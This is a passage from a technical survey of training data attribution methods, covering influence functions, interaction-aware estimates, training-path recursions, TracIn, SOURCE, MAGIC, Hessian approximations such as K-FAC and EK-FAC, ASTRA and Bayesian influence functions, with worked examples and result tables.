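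Summed influence scores ignore such interactions too. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a term for them. Let uᵢ = H⁻¹∇ℓ(zᵢ, θ̂), so that uᵢ/n is the estimated parameter change from deleting example i, and let u be the sum of these vectors over the group. If f is the quantity of interest, such as the test loss, and H_f is its Hessian, the estimate becomes

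change in f ≈ (1/n) ∇fᵀu + (1/2n²) uᵀH_f u

The first term is the usual sum of influence estimates. The second term comes from the curvature of f and splits into one contribution for each pair of examples in the group. A pair's contribution is positive when the two examples' parameter changes point in similar directions, at least where f curves upwards.

Suppose that, for deleting one mislabelled image, the first term of the estimated change in test loss is −0.010 and the second is +0.0005. For deleting ten copies of the image, the first term is ten times as large, −0.10, but the second is a hundred times as large, +0.05. The estimated reduction in test loss from deleting all ten is therefore 0.05, half of what the usual sum predicts.

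For logistic regression, Heo and colleagues show that the contribution of a pair is the product of the two examples' prediction errors and a measure of how similar their inputs are. Similar examples with the same label are redundant, so adding both to a training set helps less than the sum of their scores predicts, whereas those with different labels complement each other because together they help locate the boundary between the classes.

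Heo and colleagues tested the estimate by retraining models from scratch without groups of similar examples. They used six combinations of dataset and model, ranging from logistic regression to a small ResNet. The interaction term improved the Spearman correlation with retraining in all six, by up to 0.67. The usual sum already did well for logistic regression on handwritten digits but was close to useless in the harder cases. They chose similar examples because such groups are known to cause problems, so the gains for random groups would probably be smaller.

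The new term corrects only the step from parameters to test loss. The estimated parameter change is still a sum over the group, computed with the old Hessian, so it misses how leverage compounds among near-duplicates. The correction also does not help with K and Søgaard's pair of points if the model fits both perfectly, because their prediction errors are then zero, which makes both terms of the estimate zero.

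Interactions between examples matter when people use influence scores to choose training data. Heo and colleagues selected 5% of a pool of about 270,000 examples to fine-tune the language model Llama-3.1-8B, then measured its average score on seven tasks. Random selection gave 63.0, choosing the examples with the highest individual influence scores gave 57.3, and accounting for interactions gave 66.9. The individual scores may have ranked single examples well but still produced a poor training set, because the top-ranked examples tend to resemble one another.

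## The training path and how long influence lasts (2023 to 2025)

Averaging over many seeds makes the effect of deleting an example easier to measure, but influence functions still predict that effect from the final parameters alone. Deleting an example changes every training step that used it, and each later step then starts from slightly different parameters. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) points out that because influence functions don't account for this history, they give the same score to two copies of an example even if one appears near the start of training and the other near the end. Large language models often see each piece of training text only once, so its position could matter a lot.

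### Following a deletion step by step

Gradient descent with learning rate η and weight decay λ takes the steps

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η(gₜ + λθₜ)

where gₜ is the average gradient over a batch of b examples. Now repeat the run from the same initialisation and with the same batches, but leave out example z. Let uₜ be the first-order estimate of the gap between the two runs after t steps. Because of this gap, the gradients in the second run differ by about Cₜuₜ, where Cₜ is the Hessian of the batch loss without the penalty. Subtracting one update from the other gives

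uₜ₊₁ = (I − η(Cₜ + λI)) uₜ + (η/b) ∇ℓ(z, θₜ)

The last term appears only at steps whose batch contains z. *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD* (Hara, Nitanda and Maehara, 2019) introduced this kind of recursion for estimating influence.

Each use of z adds a small push to the parameters, and every later step rescales the earlier pushes. Along a direction where the loss has curvature c, the scaling factor is 1 − η(c + λ). With η = 0.1, this is how much of a push remains after 1,000 further steps:

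| Curvature of the loss | λ = 0 | λ = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| −0.01 | 2.72 | 1.65 |

An early example's effect fades quickly in directions of high positive curvature, but in flat directions it lasts until weight decay removes it. Where the curvature is negative, the effect grows unless λ exceeds the curvature's magnitude. The eigenvalue of −5 found in a ResNet would multiply the effect by about 1.5 per step at this learning rate, for as long as the direction stayed the same.

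### Back to the inverse Hessian

On a convex quadratic objective, the Hessian H = C + λI never changes. If every step uses the full dataset and the gradient of z stays constant, T steps of the recursion add up to

(η/n) [I + (I − ηH) + … + (I − ηH)ᵀ⁻¹] ∇ℓ(z)

where the T in the exponent is the number of steps. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue e, the gradient gets the weight (1 − (1 − ηe)ᵀ)/e, divided by n. If every eigenvalue is positive and the learning rate is small enough, this weight approaches 1/e, which gives the influence formula. The gradient of z does vary early in training, but later steps shrink those early pushes to nothing, so the path stops mattering.

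If training stops sooner, the weight equals what LiSSA, the iterative solver, gives after T terms. Early stopping therefore acts much like damping with δ = 1/(ηT). With η = 0.1 and T = 1,000, δ is 0.01, and an eigenvalue of 0.001 again gets a weight of about 95 instead of 1,000. As long as ηe is well below 1, this damping gives weights within about 30% of those from early stopping.

Here the damping reflects the model itself, whereas with LiSSA it is a side effect of the solver. If a network has barely moved along a flat direction, retraining it without z for the same number of steps would also barely move it along that direction, so some damping makes the estimate match that retraining more closely.

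The five numbers from earlier (1, 2, 3, 4 and 10) show how much the path matters. Training starts at 0 with η = 0.1 and no weight decay, and the last four columns give the change in θ from deleting the value 10:

| Steps | Trained θ | Retraining for the same number of steps | Recursion | Influence estimate | Influence estimate, δ = 1/(ηT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | −0.20 | −0.20 | −1.92 | −0.17 |
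| 7 | 2.09 | −0.98 | −0.92 | −1.58 | −0.65 |
| 20 | 3.51 | −1.49 | −1.27 | −1.30 | −0.86 |
| 100 | 4.00 | −1.50 | −1.20 | −1.20 | −1.09 |

After one step, the undamped influence estimate is almost ten times too large. By 100 steps, it equals the estimate from the recursion that follows the training path. Both omit the fifth of the effect that comes from leverage, because both are first-order estimates.

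### Retracing the steps, exactly or roughly

Hara and colleagues compute the recursion backwards. They save the parameters, batch and learning rate at every training step. They start with the test gradient at the end of training and carry this vector back one step at a time. At each step, they take its dot product with the gradient of each example in the batch, then multiply the vector by I − ηH for that step. One backward pass gives the influence of every training example on one test quantity.

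They tested the method on sets of 200 training examples, using a network with two layers of eight units, and compared its estimates with the results of retraining without each example. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, averaged 0.75 on census data, 0.45 on newsgroup posts and 0.45 on handwritten digits, against 0.54, 0.37 and 0.27 for Koh and Liang's formula. The formula used damping of δ = 1, which may have reduced its accuracy. The method was also more accurate with logistic regression, where the loss is convex, probably because training there stopped after 5 to 20 passes through the data.

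Storage is the main obstacle. A model with a billion parameters takes about 4 gigabytes, so saving 10,000 steps would take 40 terabytes.

TracIn, from Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, is much cheaper. It uses a handful of saved checkpoints and no Hessian:

TracIn(z, z_test) = Σᵢ ηᵢ ∇ℓ(z, θᵢ)ᵀ ∇ℓ(z_test, θᵢ)

Each term approximates how much a training step on z at checkpoint i lowers the test loss. In the idealised version, with one example per step, the scores of all the training examples add up to the total fall in test loss during training. TracIn therefore divides this fall among the training examples, and does not estimate what the test loss would have been without z. Pruthi and colleagues prefer this target because deleting one of several near-copies may have no effect even if the copies have a large effect together.

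The main test was finding the wrong labels when a ResNet-56 was trained on small colour photographs, 10% of them mislabelled. The fifth of the images with the highest self-influence contained more than 80% of the errors, whereas influence functions found fewer than 50%. Both methods used only the last layer. This is good evidence that checkpoints from earlier in training help find mislabelled data, but the experiment did not test predictions about the effect of deleting training examples.

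When TracIn is used to estimate the effect of deleting a training example, it omits the factors by which later training steps rescale the effect of earlier updates. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues derive the missing term and show that, when they retrained the language model BERT with plain gradient descent, leaving it out added error for all but the smallest perturbation.

### The case that influence fades

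Schioppa and colleagues then asked how long any first-order estimate can remain accurate. Suppose two runs differ only by a change of size ε in the weighting of the data. If S is the sum of the learning rates so far, they prove that

gap between the parameters ≤ C ε S (1 + exp(2AS))

C is an upper bound on the extra gradient from the reweighting, and A is an upper bound on how fast the loss and its gradient change with the parameters. With A = 10, raising S from 0.1 to 1 increases the exponential from about 7 to about 500 million.

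The gap could grow more slowly than its upper bound, so they measured it. They took partly trained models, gave 16 training examples extra weight and continued training. For both BERT and a ResNet, the gap grew exponentially with S, steeply at first and then more slowly. In BERT's slower phase, a straight line fitted the logarithm of the gap with an R² of at least 0.9 and a slope of 30 to 130, depending on ε.

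A first-order estimate can still work under exponential growth, because the recursion can grow exponentially too. The varying slope is stronger evidence of failure, because if the gap were proportional to ε, changing ε would shift the line up or down without changing its slope.

To see what this does to influence scores, they chose 32 training and 16 test examples and computed a score for each pair at a fixed checkpoint. For each training example, they continued training while subtracting a hundredth of its loss from the batch loss at every step. The batch order and the random numbers used for dropout stayed the same across runs. At each step they correlated the 512 scores with the actual changes in test loss. They repeated the experiment 25 times for BERT and 9 times for the ResNet.

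For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps but soon fell and then oscillated around zero. For the ResNet, TracIn's correlation peaked at only about 0.3 and fell more slowly. The correlation also fell for T5, another language model, and for a vision transformer, where it had reached a high peak. BERT's correlation fell more slowly with plain gradient descent than with Adam. Adding TracIn checkpoints did not help.

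The runs shared their batches, so noise from random seeds cannot explain the decline. A convex quadratic would not produce it either, because scores from the inverse Hessian should then become more accurate with further training, as the weights approach 1/e.

Schioppa and colleagues conclude that influence functions can predict the effects of only a limited number of fine-tuning steps, and that retraining from scratch is the wrong test. They propose using influence functions within that short range to correct a model's mistakes. In a dataset of toxic comments, they paired 14 misclassified comments with influential training comments that had wrong labels. Fine-tuning on the corrected labels fixed a prediction in 3.0 steps on average, compared with 5.1 when they shuffled the pairs.

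Two features of the fading experiment limit how widely its conclusion applies. The scores were computed only from the starting checkpoint, so they did not reflect the training path that followed. The perturbation was also large. In a dataset of 50,000 images, each image has an average weight of 1/50,000 per step, so subtracting a hundredth of its loss at every step amounts to deleting it about 500 times. A linear estimate should stay accurate for longer after a single deletion.

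The experiment is also weak evidence about weight decay, which was 10⁻⁴ for the ResNet and 5 × 10⁻⁶ for BERT. Weight decay shrinks an old push to about exp(−λS) of its original size, which would remove about a third of it over the ResNet's full 200 epochs.

### When the effect itself shrinks

In the BERT and ResNet experiments, the gap between the runs grew while the scores became less accurate. Wang and colleagues studied a different kind of fading, in which the example's own effect on the final model shrinks. When they approximate each batch's curvature using the gradients of its examples, the recursion shows that a later example weakens an earlier one's effect most if their gradients are similar. For instance, an early text about quantum computing matters less to the final model if many similar texts follow it.

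They applied the method to the language model Pythia-410M, trained on 1% of the Pile, a large text collection. Estimated influence was very high for the first batches, stayed low for a long stretch, and then rose gradually towards the end of training. They suggest that the first batches matter because their gradients are exceptionally large, while many later training steps weaken the effects of examples from the middle.

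A training experiment gives this pattern some support. Selecting data only during the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 worked almost as well as selecting it throughout, and selection took less than a fifth of the computation. The comparison with actual deletions was much smaller, using a perceptron trained on handwritten digits. In that test, the estimates had a high rank correlation with the results of retraining, while ordinary influence functions had a very weak one.

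The approximate curvature has no negative eigenvalues, so with a small enough learning rate, the method can only predict that a perturbation to the parameters shrinks or stays the same size. It therefore cannot detect the kind of growth that Schioppa and colleagues measured.

The theory also looks more favourable under other assumptions. Hara and colleagues had already proved an error bound for non-convex losses that grows exponentially with the square root of the number of steps. Wang and colleagues prove a bound that does not depend on the number of steps when the learning rate decays in a common way, although they acknowledge that the proof simplifies real training. Both results are upper bounds, so they do not contradict each other.

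### SOURCE

Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, approximate the recursion from a few checkpoints. Their method, SOURCE, divides training into segments, usually three, and treats the average Hessian and gradient as constant within each. For a segment of K steps, the pushes from z add up to

(1/n) (I − exp(−ηKH)) H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

Each later segment then multiplies the result by its own exp(−ηKH). With η = 0.1 and K = 1,000, an effect from the first segment keeps 82% of its size after the other two if the eigenvalue is 0.001, but 14% if it is 0.01. With a single segment, SOURCE is close to an influence function with damping of 1/(ηT), so the length of training sets the damping without tuning.

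To make this practical, Bae and colleagues use EK-FAC, a layer-by-layer approximation of the Gauss-Newton Hessian. They compared SOURCE with other methods by retraining on random halves of the data and averaging over seeds. These are the linear datamodeling scores for a perceptron trained on 10% of FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images:

| Method | Scores from one model | Scores averaged over ten models |
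|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Influence functions | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| SOURCE, cheaper version | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| SOURCE | 0.46 | 0.53 |

When each method used one model, SOURCE also had the highest score on every other task, including fine-tuning BERT and GPT-2. With ten models, it scored highest on every task except CIFAR-10. All the methods scored much lower for single deletions, probably because of noise in the retraining.

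Part of the advantage over influence functions may come from damping. The influence-function baseline used damping of δ = 10⁻⁸, whereas the learning rate, momentum and number of steps for FashionMNIST imply damping of about 0.002 for the whole run. A baseline with that much damping would have been a fairer comparison. Still, three segments usually worked better than one, which suggests that following the training path helps beyond the effect of damping.

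The clearest evidence for SOURCE comes from models that break the assumptions of influence functions. In networks trained for only three epochs on noisy data, influence functions did worse than TracIn, and SOURCE did best. In linear models, SOURCE was well ahead after a few epochs, and the gap narrowed as training continued. When a network was trained on one dataset and then another, SOURCE also predicted the effect of removing data from the first stage well. Ordinary influence functions cannot separate the two stages.

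SOURCE needs gradients and curvature at every checkpoint, so with six checkpoints it takes about six times as much compute as influence functions with EK-FAC. A version that first averages the parameters within each segment reduces this to three times.

### MAGIC

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the derivative through training exactly. It fixes the initialisation, the data order and all other randomness, so that each set of example weights leads to one definite model. It aims to predict how this particular model would have turned out with different data. Fixing the randomness eliminates the variation between runs, which is a source of irreducible error for methods that predict only the average over seeds.

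MAGIC works backwards from the test loss, much as Hara and colleagues did, but it also handles Adam by tracking the optimiser's internal averages along with the parameters. An algorithm called REPLAY saves a small number of training states and recomputes the others when needed. The number saved grows only with the logarithm of the number of training steps.

Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% subsets of the training data and retrained under the same conditions. For a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, MAGIC's linear datamodeling score was 0.96, compared with about 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned on instructions by training small added matrices, MAGIC scored 0.97, while existing methods did no better than chance. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes in loss almost exactly, while existing methods got the order of magnitude wrong.

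These are by far the best results for predicting data removal in networks of this size. The comparison somewhat favours MAGIC, because the other methods were not given the data order, which partly determined the correct answer. The experiments removed groups of examples rather than single ones, but a linear estimate should be at least as accurate for smaller changes.

Accuracy fell as the removed share grew to 20%. An exact derivative describes only small changes in an example's weight, so it can miss the effect of deleting the example entirely. The earlier model with two parameters, a and b, is an extreme case. After long training, any positive weight on the example requiring a = 2 leads to (2, 0), so the derivative is zero, but deleting that example leads to (1, 1).

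MAGIC also requires training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in the data weights changes the derivative only slightly. Ilyas and Engstrom note that many standard training procedures are not smooth and that finding a smooth variant can take work. A simple fix is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the initialisation, but MAGIC then cannot attribute anything to the data used in those steps. This would leave out important influences if the first batches matter as much as they appeared to in Pythia-410M.

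MAGIC takes 3 to 5 times as much computation as training the model, for each test example. For a single CIFAR-10 image it took 15 minutes on one GPU, and the existing methods took 20 to 100 times as long. But MAGIC's computation grows in proportion to the number of test examples, while that of the existing methods hardly grows, so MAGIC suits problems with one quantity of interest. *GUILD* (2026), for example, uses MAGIC to estimate how each demonstration affects the performance of a policy trained by imitation. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) addresses the harder problem of attributing many test examples at once.

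### Do the results conflict?

The fading experiments suggest that influence predicts only short fine-tuning, yet MAGIC predicts the results of whole training runs. The conditions were very different:

| | Fading experiments | SOURCE | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the estimate | One checkpoint, before the further training | Usually six checkpoints | Every training step |
| Change to the data | One example, down-weighted at every step | Random subsets, often half the data | Random subsets, 1% to 20% of the data |
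| Retraining | Same batches, from the checkpoint | From the start, averaged over seeds | Same initialisation and batches |
| Training procedure | Standard | Standard | Adjusted where necessary to be smooth |

Removing 1% of CIFAR-10 removes the same total weight as subtracting a hundredth of one image's loss at every step, but it spreads the change over 500 images, whose differing effects on the model partly cancel. The model therefore probably changes less, so a linear estimate stays accurate for longer.

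Smoothness matters at least as much. The BERT slopes varied with ε, which suggests that the response to reweighting was not linear, and MAGIC's requirement excludes training runs where the response is severely nonlinear. SOURCE had no such requirement, but its scores were much lower and measured only rankings of average outcomes.

The findings are therefore compatible, but the conclusion that influence predicts only short fine-tuning should be limited to scores computed once, at a checkpoint. A derivative computed through the whole training run can remain accurate to the end, at least for small changes and smooth training. Applying MAGIC to the same BERT and ResNet runs would show how much of the fading came from using a single checkpoint and how much from training that no linear estimate could predict.

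## Does a more accurate Hessian give a better estimate? (2023 to 2026)

SOURCE and ordinary influence functions both need an inverse Hessian, which nobody can compute exactly for a large network. Most current software instead uses a simpler matrix that drops part of the curvature, ignores interactions between layers and compresses what remains of each layer into two small matrices. Each simplification makes the matrix less accurate, but doesn't necessarily make the influence estimates worse, because the influence formula is itself an approximation.

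### The Gauss-Newton term and the remainder

The Hessian of the training objective has three parts:

H = G + R + λI

G is the Gauss-Newton Hessian, and λI comes from weight decay. The remainder R contains the network's own second derivatives:

R = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₖ gᵢₖ ∇²uᵢₖ

where uᵢₖ is the k-th output for training example i, and gᵢₖ is the slope of the loss with respect to that output.

R is zero if the network fits every example perfectly or if its outputs are linear in the parameters, as they nearly are in very wide networks. Hong and colleagues point out that in ReLU networks, the entries of R linking two weights in the same layer are zero, but those linking weights in different layers may not be.

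R can be nonzero even at a minimum of the training objective. For example, a network with two weights that predicts w₁w₂, trained with squared error and λ = 1 on a single example labelled 2, can end at w₁ = w₂ = 1, where it predicts 1. The exact Hessian at that point has 2s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, while G + λI has 2s on the diagonal and 1s elsewhere. If the example's weight in the loss increases slightly, the prediction rises at a rate of 1, which the exact Hessian gives correctly, but G + λI gives 0.67. The next simplification ignores the interaction between the two network weights by setting the off-diagonal 1s to 0. This restores the correct rate, so a cruder matrix can give a better estimate when its errors cancel.

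Dropping R removes all the negative curvature of the loss, which makes the estimate steadier. Suppose G contributes 0.01 to the curvature in some direction and R contributes −0.015. The exact weight in the inverse is 1/(−0.005) = −200, and the Gauss-Newton weight is 1/0.01 = 100. If a different sample of data gives −0.011 for R, the exact weight becomes −1,000, while the Gauss-Newton weight stays at 100.

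The damped Gauss-Newton formula then estimates the PBRF rather than the movement of a stationary point. *Steering by Influence* presents this as an advantage, because the formula gives little weight to directions that would broadly change the model's predictions.

### From one large matrix to two small ones

The block-diagonal approximation sets the curvature between layers to zero. Each layer's block is then inverted separately, as if the other layers stayed fixed. The discarded entries measure how similarly changes in two layers affect the outputs. Hong and colleagues cite theory suggesting that these entries become relatively small in networks with one hidden layer and many classes, but it is unclear whether this holds for deeper networks.

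K-FAC simplifies the matrix for each layer. Let a be the layer's inputs for one example, and let b be the gradient with respect to its outputs before the activation function. The gradient for each weight is an entry of a multiplied by an entry of b, so the layer's Gauss-Newton matrix is

average of (aaᵀ ⊗ bbᵀ)

where ⊗, the Kronecker product, multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. K-FAC replaces the average of the products with the product of the averages:

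(average of aaᵀ) ⊗ (average of bbᵀ)

This approximation would be exact if the inputs and gradients were independent. The gradients b are computed with labels sampled from the model's predictions, because the real labels would give the empirical Fisher, which is a different matrix.

For a layer with one weight, suppose two examples have inputs of 0 and 2 and gradients of 0 and 2. The correct value is the average of the squared input times the squared gradient, which is (0 + 16) / 2 = 8. K-FAC averages the squared inputs and squared gradients separately, then multiplies the averages to get 2 × 2 = 4. If the gradients are 2 and 0 instead, the correct value is 0, but K-FAC still gives 4. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026) notes that K-FAC is exact for linear networks with squared error. In a single-layer network of this kind, the sampled gradients do not depend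 on the inputs.

EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors but recalculates each eigenvalue as the average squared gradient along that eigenvector. In the one-weight layer, this gives the correct values of 8 and 0. With more weights, the eigenvectors can be wrong, and EK-FAC does not correct them.

Heo and colleagues cite a proof that EK-FAC is at least as accurate as K-FAC, measured by the squared differences between the entries of each approximation and those of the matrix it approximates. This does not guarantee better influence estimates, because they use the inverse of that matrix. The inverse depends most on small eigenvalues, while large ones dominate the squared differences.

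K-FAC and EK-FAC need far less storage than the full matrix. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full matrix has a trillion entries and takes 4 terabytes at four bytes each. K-FAC stores two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices, which take 8 megabytes, or 500,000 times less. EK-FAC adds a million corrected eigenvalues, for a total of 12 megabytes.

### Where weight decay and damping enter

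Weight decay and damping together add λ + δ to every eigenvalue. To make the exact Hessian positive definite, this total must be larger than the magnitude of any negative curvature of the loss, but any positive total is enough for the other matrices.

Adding a constant to K-FAC's matrix leaves its eigenvectors unchanged. If aᵢ and sⱼ are eigenvalues of the two small matrices, the corresponding direction has this weight in the inverse:

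1 / (aᵢsⱼ + λ + δ)

EK-FAC replaces aᵢsⱼ with the corrected eigenvalue. The small matrices describe only the loss, so the software has to add the weight decay term λ separately. If it adds only δ, δ has to account for weight decay as well.

Strong damping can hide the difference between a good approximation and a poor one. Suppose the true eigenvalue is 0.0008 and K-FAC gives 0.0004. With damping δ = 0.00001, the true and K-FAC weights are 1,235 and 2,439, but with δ = 0.01 they are 93 and 96.

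Stable influence scores are weak evidence of an accurate Hessian. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026), which studies vision-language models, inverted a damped empirical Fisher built from a sample of examples. Influence rankings based on separate samples had a Spearman correlation of 0.993. But outside the directions covered by each sample, the inverse was close to a multiple of the identity matrix, which ignores curvature. The rankings may have agreed partly because curvature hardly affected them.

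### Five matrices on small networks

Hong and colleagues tested whether a more accurate Hessian gives better influence estimates. They used 1,797 images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels, and trained on about 90% of them. Their networks used tanh units, which keep R from vanishing within layers. The largest network had only about 9,600 parameters, so they could compare the exact Hessian with the Gauss-Newton, block-diagonal Gauss-Newton, EK-FAC and K-FAC matrices.

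They varied training time (10, 100 or 1,000 epochs), depth (1, 4 or 8 layers) and width (16 to 128 units). For each setting, they trained 5,000 models, 50 on each of 100 random halves of the training data. They scored the estimates by LDS.

Hong and colleagues used networks trained without weight decay. They inverted the matrices without damping, because damping would affect each matrix differently and bias the comparison. Instead, they ignored every direction whose eigenvalue was 0.0001 or smaller in absolute value and inverted each matrix on the remaining directions.

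More accurate matrices generally gave higher scores. The exact Hessian scored about as well as Gauss-Newton or better, followed by block-diagonal Gauss-Newton, then EK-FAC, then K-FAC. The exact Hessian kept any negative eigenvalues beyond the cutoff, so good estimates here did not require discarding negative curvature. The differences between the methods' scores shrank as training continued, and all the scores fell with depth.

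Hong and colleagues also measured how much each simplification added to the error in the matrix and how much it reduced the LDS. In each cell below, the first number is its percentage share of the total matrix error and the second is its share of the total loss in LDS:

| Depth, width, epochs | Dropping R | Ignoring links between layers | Block-diagonal to EK-FAC | EK-FAC to K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
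| 8, 16, 10 | 4 / 72 | 7 / 13 | 30 / −2 | 60 / 18 |
| 8, 16, 100 | 3 / 19 | 13 / 26 | 27 / 30 | 58 / 24 |
| 8, 16, 1,000 | 0 / 5 | 8 / 47 | 51 / 9 | 41 / 39 |
| 4, 16, 100 | 0 / 40 | 9 / 25 | 39 / 12 | 52 / 24 |
| 1, 16, 100 | 0 / 12 | 7 / 9 | 29 / 34 | 65 / 46 |
| 1, 32, 100 | 1 / 12 | 20 / 47 | 9 / 10 | 70 / 31 |
| 1, 64, 100 | 4 / 19 | 22 / 25 | 39 / 21 | 35 / 35 |
| 1, 128, 100 | 9 / 14 | 20 / 43 | 26 / 10 | 45 / 32 |

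In their abstract, they attribute most of the matrix error and most of the loss in LDS to K-FAC's inaccurate eigenvalues. The table supports this only for the matrix error, where the eigenvalues (last column) account for the largest share in six of the eight settings. They account for less than half of the loss in LDS in every setting, and for the largest share in only two. After 10 epochs, dropping R caused 4% of the matrix error but 72% of the loss in LDS.

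The mismatch may arise partly because the error measure penalises underestimated eigenvalues much more than overestimated ones. It multiplies a gradient by the approximate inverse and then by the exact Hessian, and measures how far the result is from the original gradient. If the eigenvectors are right but an eigenvalue is ten times too small, the squared error in that direction is 81, compared with 0.81 if the eigenvalue is ten times too large. A few eigenvalues that K-FAC makes much too small could therefore dominate the total error without affecting the ranking as much.

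Other measurements in the study help explain the pattern. R made up a much smaller share of the Hessian late in training, when the network fits the data better. Curvature between layers grew strongly with depth. K-FAC's eigenvectors also matched the true ones less well in deeper networks, and EK-FAC cannot fix this mismatch.

This is good evidence that the choice of matrix can matter, but the shares in the table may not hold for other models. Hong and colleagues tested one small dataset and no convolutional networks or transformers, and their estimates were noisiest for short training and deep networks. They did not vary the cutoff, which may have removed more directions from one matrix than from another. They also used no weight decay, so the study cannot show whether regularisation makes the choice of matrix less important. Geertsema and Geertsema's earlier tests of J did use weight decay,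 and the exact Hessian still did clearly better than Gauss-Newton on handwritten digits.

### ASTRA

*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* introduces ASTRA, which uses EK-FAC as the starting point for an iterative solver. If v is the test gradient, P the EK-FAC matrix and G̃ the Gauss-Newton Hessian of a random batch, each step is

tⱼ₊₁ = tⱼ − α(P + δI)⁻¹[(G̃ + δI)tⱼ − v]

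The expression in square brackets is the remaining error in the solution. ASTRA multiplies the correction by EK-FAC's inverse, which speeds up convergence in the low-curvature directions where LiSSA is slow. The solution gradually moves from the EK-FAC estimate to the damped Gauss-Newton one.

For example, suppose a direction has an eigenvalue of 0.001, EK-FAC estimates it as 0.002, and damping is negligible. The correct weight is 1/0.001 = 1,000. LiSSA starts from zero and reaches a weight of about 20 after 200 steps with α = 0.1. ASTRA starts from EK-FAC's weight of 500 and reaches about 820, also after 200 steps, with α = 0.01, the step size in several of its experiments.

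The experiments covered small fully connected networks, a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 and GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. ASTRA and EK-FAC used the same damping, so comparing them is a fair test of the solver. ASTRA improved the LDS in almost every setting. Single-model estimates often scored around 0.5, and averaging over several models often raised the score to 0.6.

The gain was especially large for the ResNet-9, where averaged ASTRA estimates scored 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC. For convolutional layers, EK-FAC also assumes that gradients at different positions in an image are uncorrelated and have the same statistics at every position. The ResNet-9 result suggests that some of the poor scores for influence functions in convolutional networks came from the approximate inverse. ASTRA requires up to a few hundred extra steps for each test example.

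The researchers also tested which directions matter by restricting the estimates to those whose EK-FAC eigenvalues exceeded various thresholds, using two image datasets and light damping (δ = 0.0001). Estimates restricted to high-curvature directions had lower scores. Scores also kept rising after the solver had converged in those directions, as it improved the solution in flatter ones. This counts against discarding all but the largest eigenvalues, as the Arnoldi method does, at least for predicting the results of retraining.

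*A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* (2026) reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion, that low-curvature directions can safely be dropped once the matrix is regularised. Both findings can be true, because its analysis covers only whether the result stays close to the damped influence estimate, not whether that estimate matches retraining.

### Sampling instead of inverting

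Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid inverting the Hessian. They start from the trained parameters and take many small training steps with random noise added, while a pull of strength γ keeps the parameters near their starting point. At each step they record the loss on every training and test example. The Bayesian influence of a training example on a test example is minus the covariance of their losses. If the two losses rise and fall together, giving the training example more weight should lower the test loss.

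The sampler aims to visit parameters θ with a probability proportional to

exp(−N L(θ) − (γ/2)‖θ − θ̂‖²)

where L is the average training loss and N controls how strongly the loss constrains the sampling. Near a minimum where the loss is roughly quadratic, this is a normal distribution with covariance

(NH + γI)⁻¹ = (1/N)(H + (γ/N)I)⁻¹

where H is the Hessian of L. The main term of the Bayesian influence is therefore the damped influence formula, apart from a constant factor, with δ = γ/N. Further terms capture some of the curvature of the individual losses.

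In the five-number example, with N = 5 and γ = 0, the covariance between θ and the loss on the value 10 is −1.2, the same as the undamped estimate of the effect of removing that value. With γ = 5, the covariance is −0.6, the same as the estimate with δ = 1.

The damping in the experiments was very strong by this measure. For a ResNet-9, Kreer and colleagues used γ = 10,000 and N = 200, which corresponds to δ = 50, while their EK-FAC baseline used δ = 0.00000001. The conversion is rough, since the loss may not be quadratic over the sampled region and the sampler may not reach its target distribution, but the two methods were probably estimating quite different quantities.

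On CIFAR-10, the Bayesian estimates matched EK-FAC within the margin of error. They did slightly better when the test was restricted to a small part of the training data, and slightly worse on larger parts. For Pythia-14M, a small language model, the LDS was 0.110 for the Bayesian method, 0.221 for EK-FAC and 0.198 for the plain gradient dot product. The Bayesian score was the best from a wide search over settings, and Kreer and colleagues attribute the poor result to the difficulty of sampling.

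The CIFAR-10 comparison is weak evidence about accuracy. Kreer and colleagues trained the original model for eight epochs but the retrained models for only one, so the retrained models do not show what the original would have been with less data. Scores also varied substantially between random seeds, although the methods mostly agreed within each seed. As printed, their scoring formula ranks test images within each subset, whereas the usual LDS ranks subsets for each test image, so their scores may not be comparable with those from other studies.

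### Tests from 2026

Sindlinger and colleagues agree with Hong and colleagues on the broad ranking of methods but not on the benefit of the eigenvalue correction. In their GPT-2-type models, K-FAC was the most consistent method for finding relevant training sentences, and gradient similarity was the weakest. EK-FAC, which adds the eigenvalue correction to K-FAC, did not clearly improve on it. Sindlinger and colleagues used compressed gradients and a single seed, and they scored retrieval instead of predictions about retraining, so their results do not directly contradict those of Hong and colleagues.

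*dattri-LLM* (2026), a software library for language models, compares full EK-FAC with a compressed version. The reference was the effect of leaving out an example while keeping the rest of the training path the same. Damping was a tenth of the average eigenvalue in each layer. These are the Spearman correlations in three settings:

| Setting | Compressed EK-FAC | Full EK-FAC |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest to compute | 0.699 | 0.664 |
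| Intermediate | 0.420 | 0.434 |
| Slowest to compute | 0.303 | 0.402 |

The full version was clearly better only in the slowest setting, where it took 3,444 seconds instead of 126.

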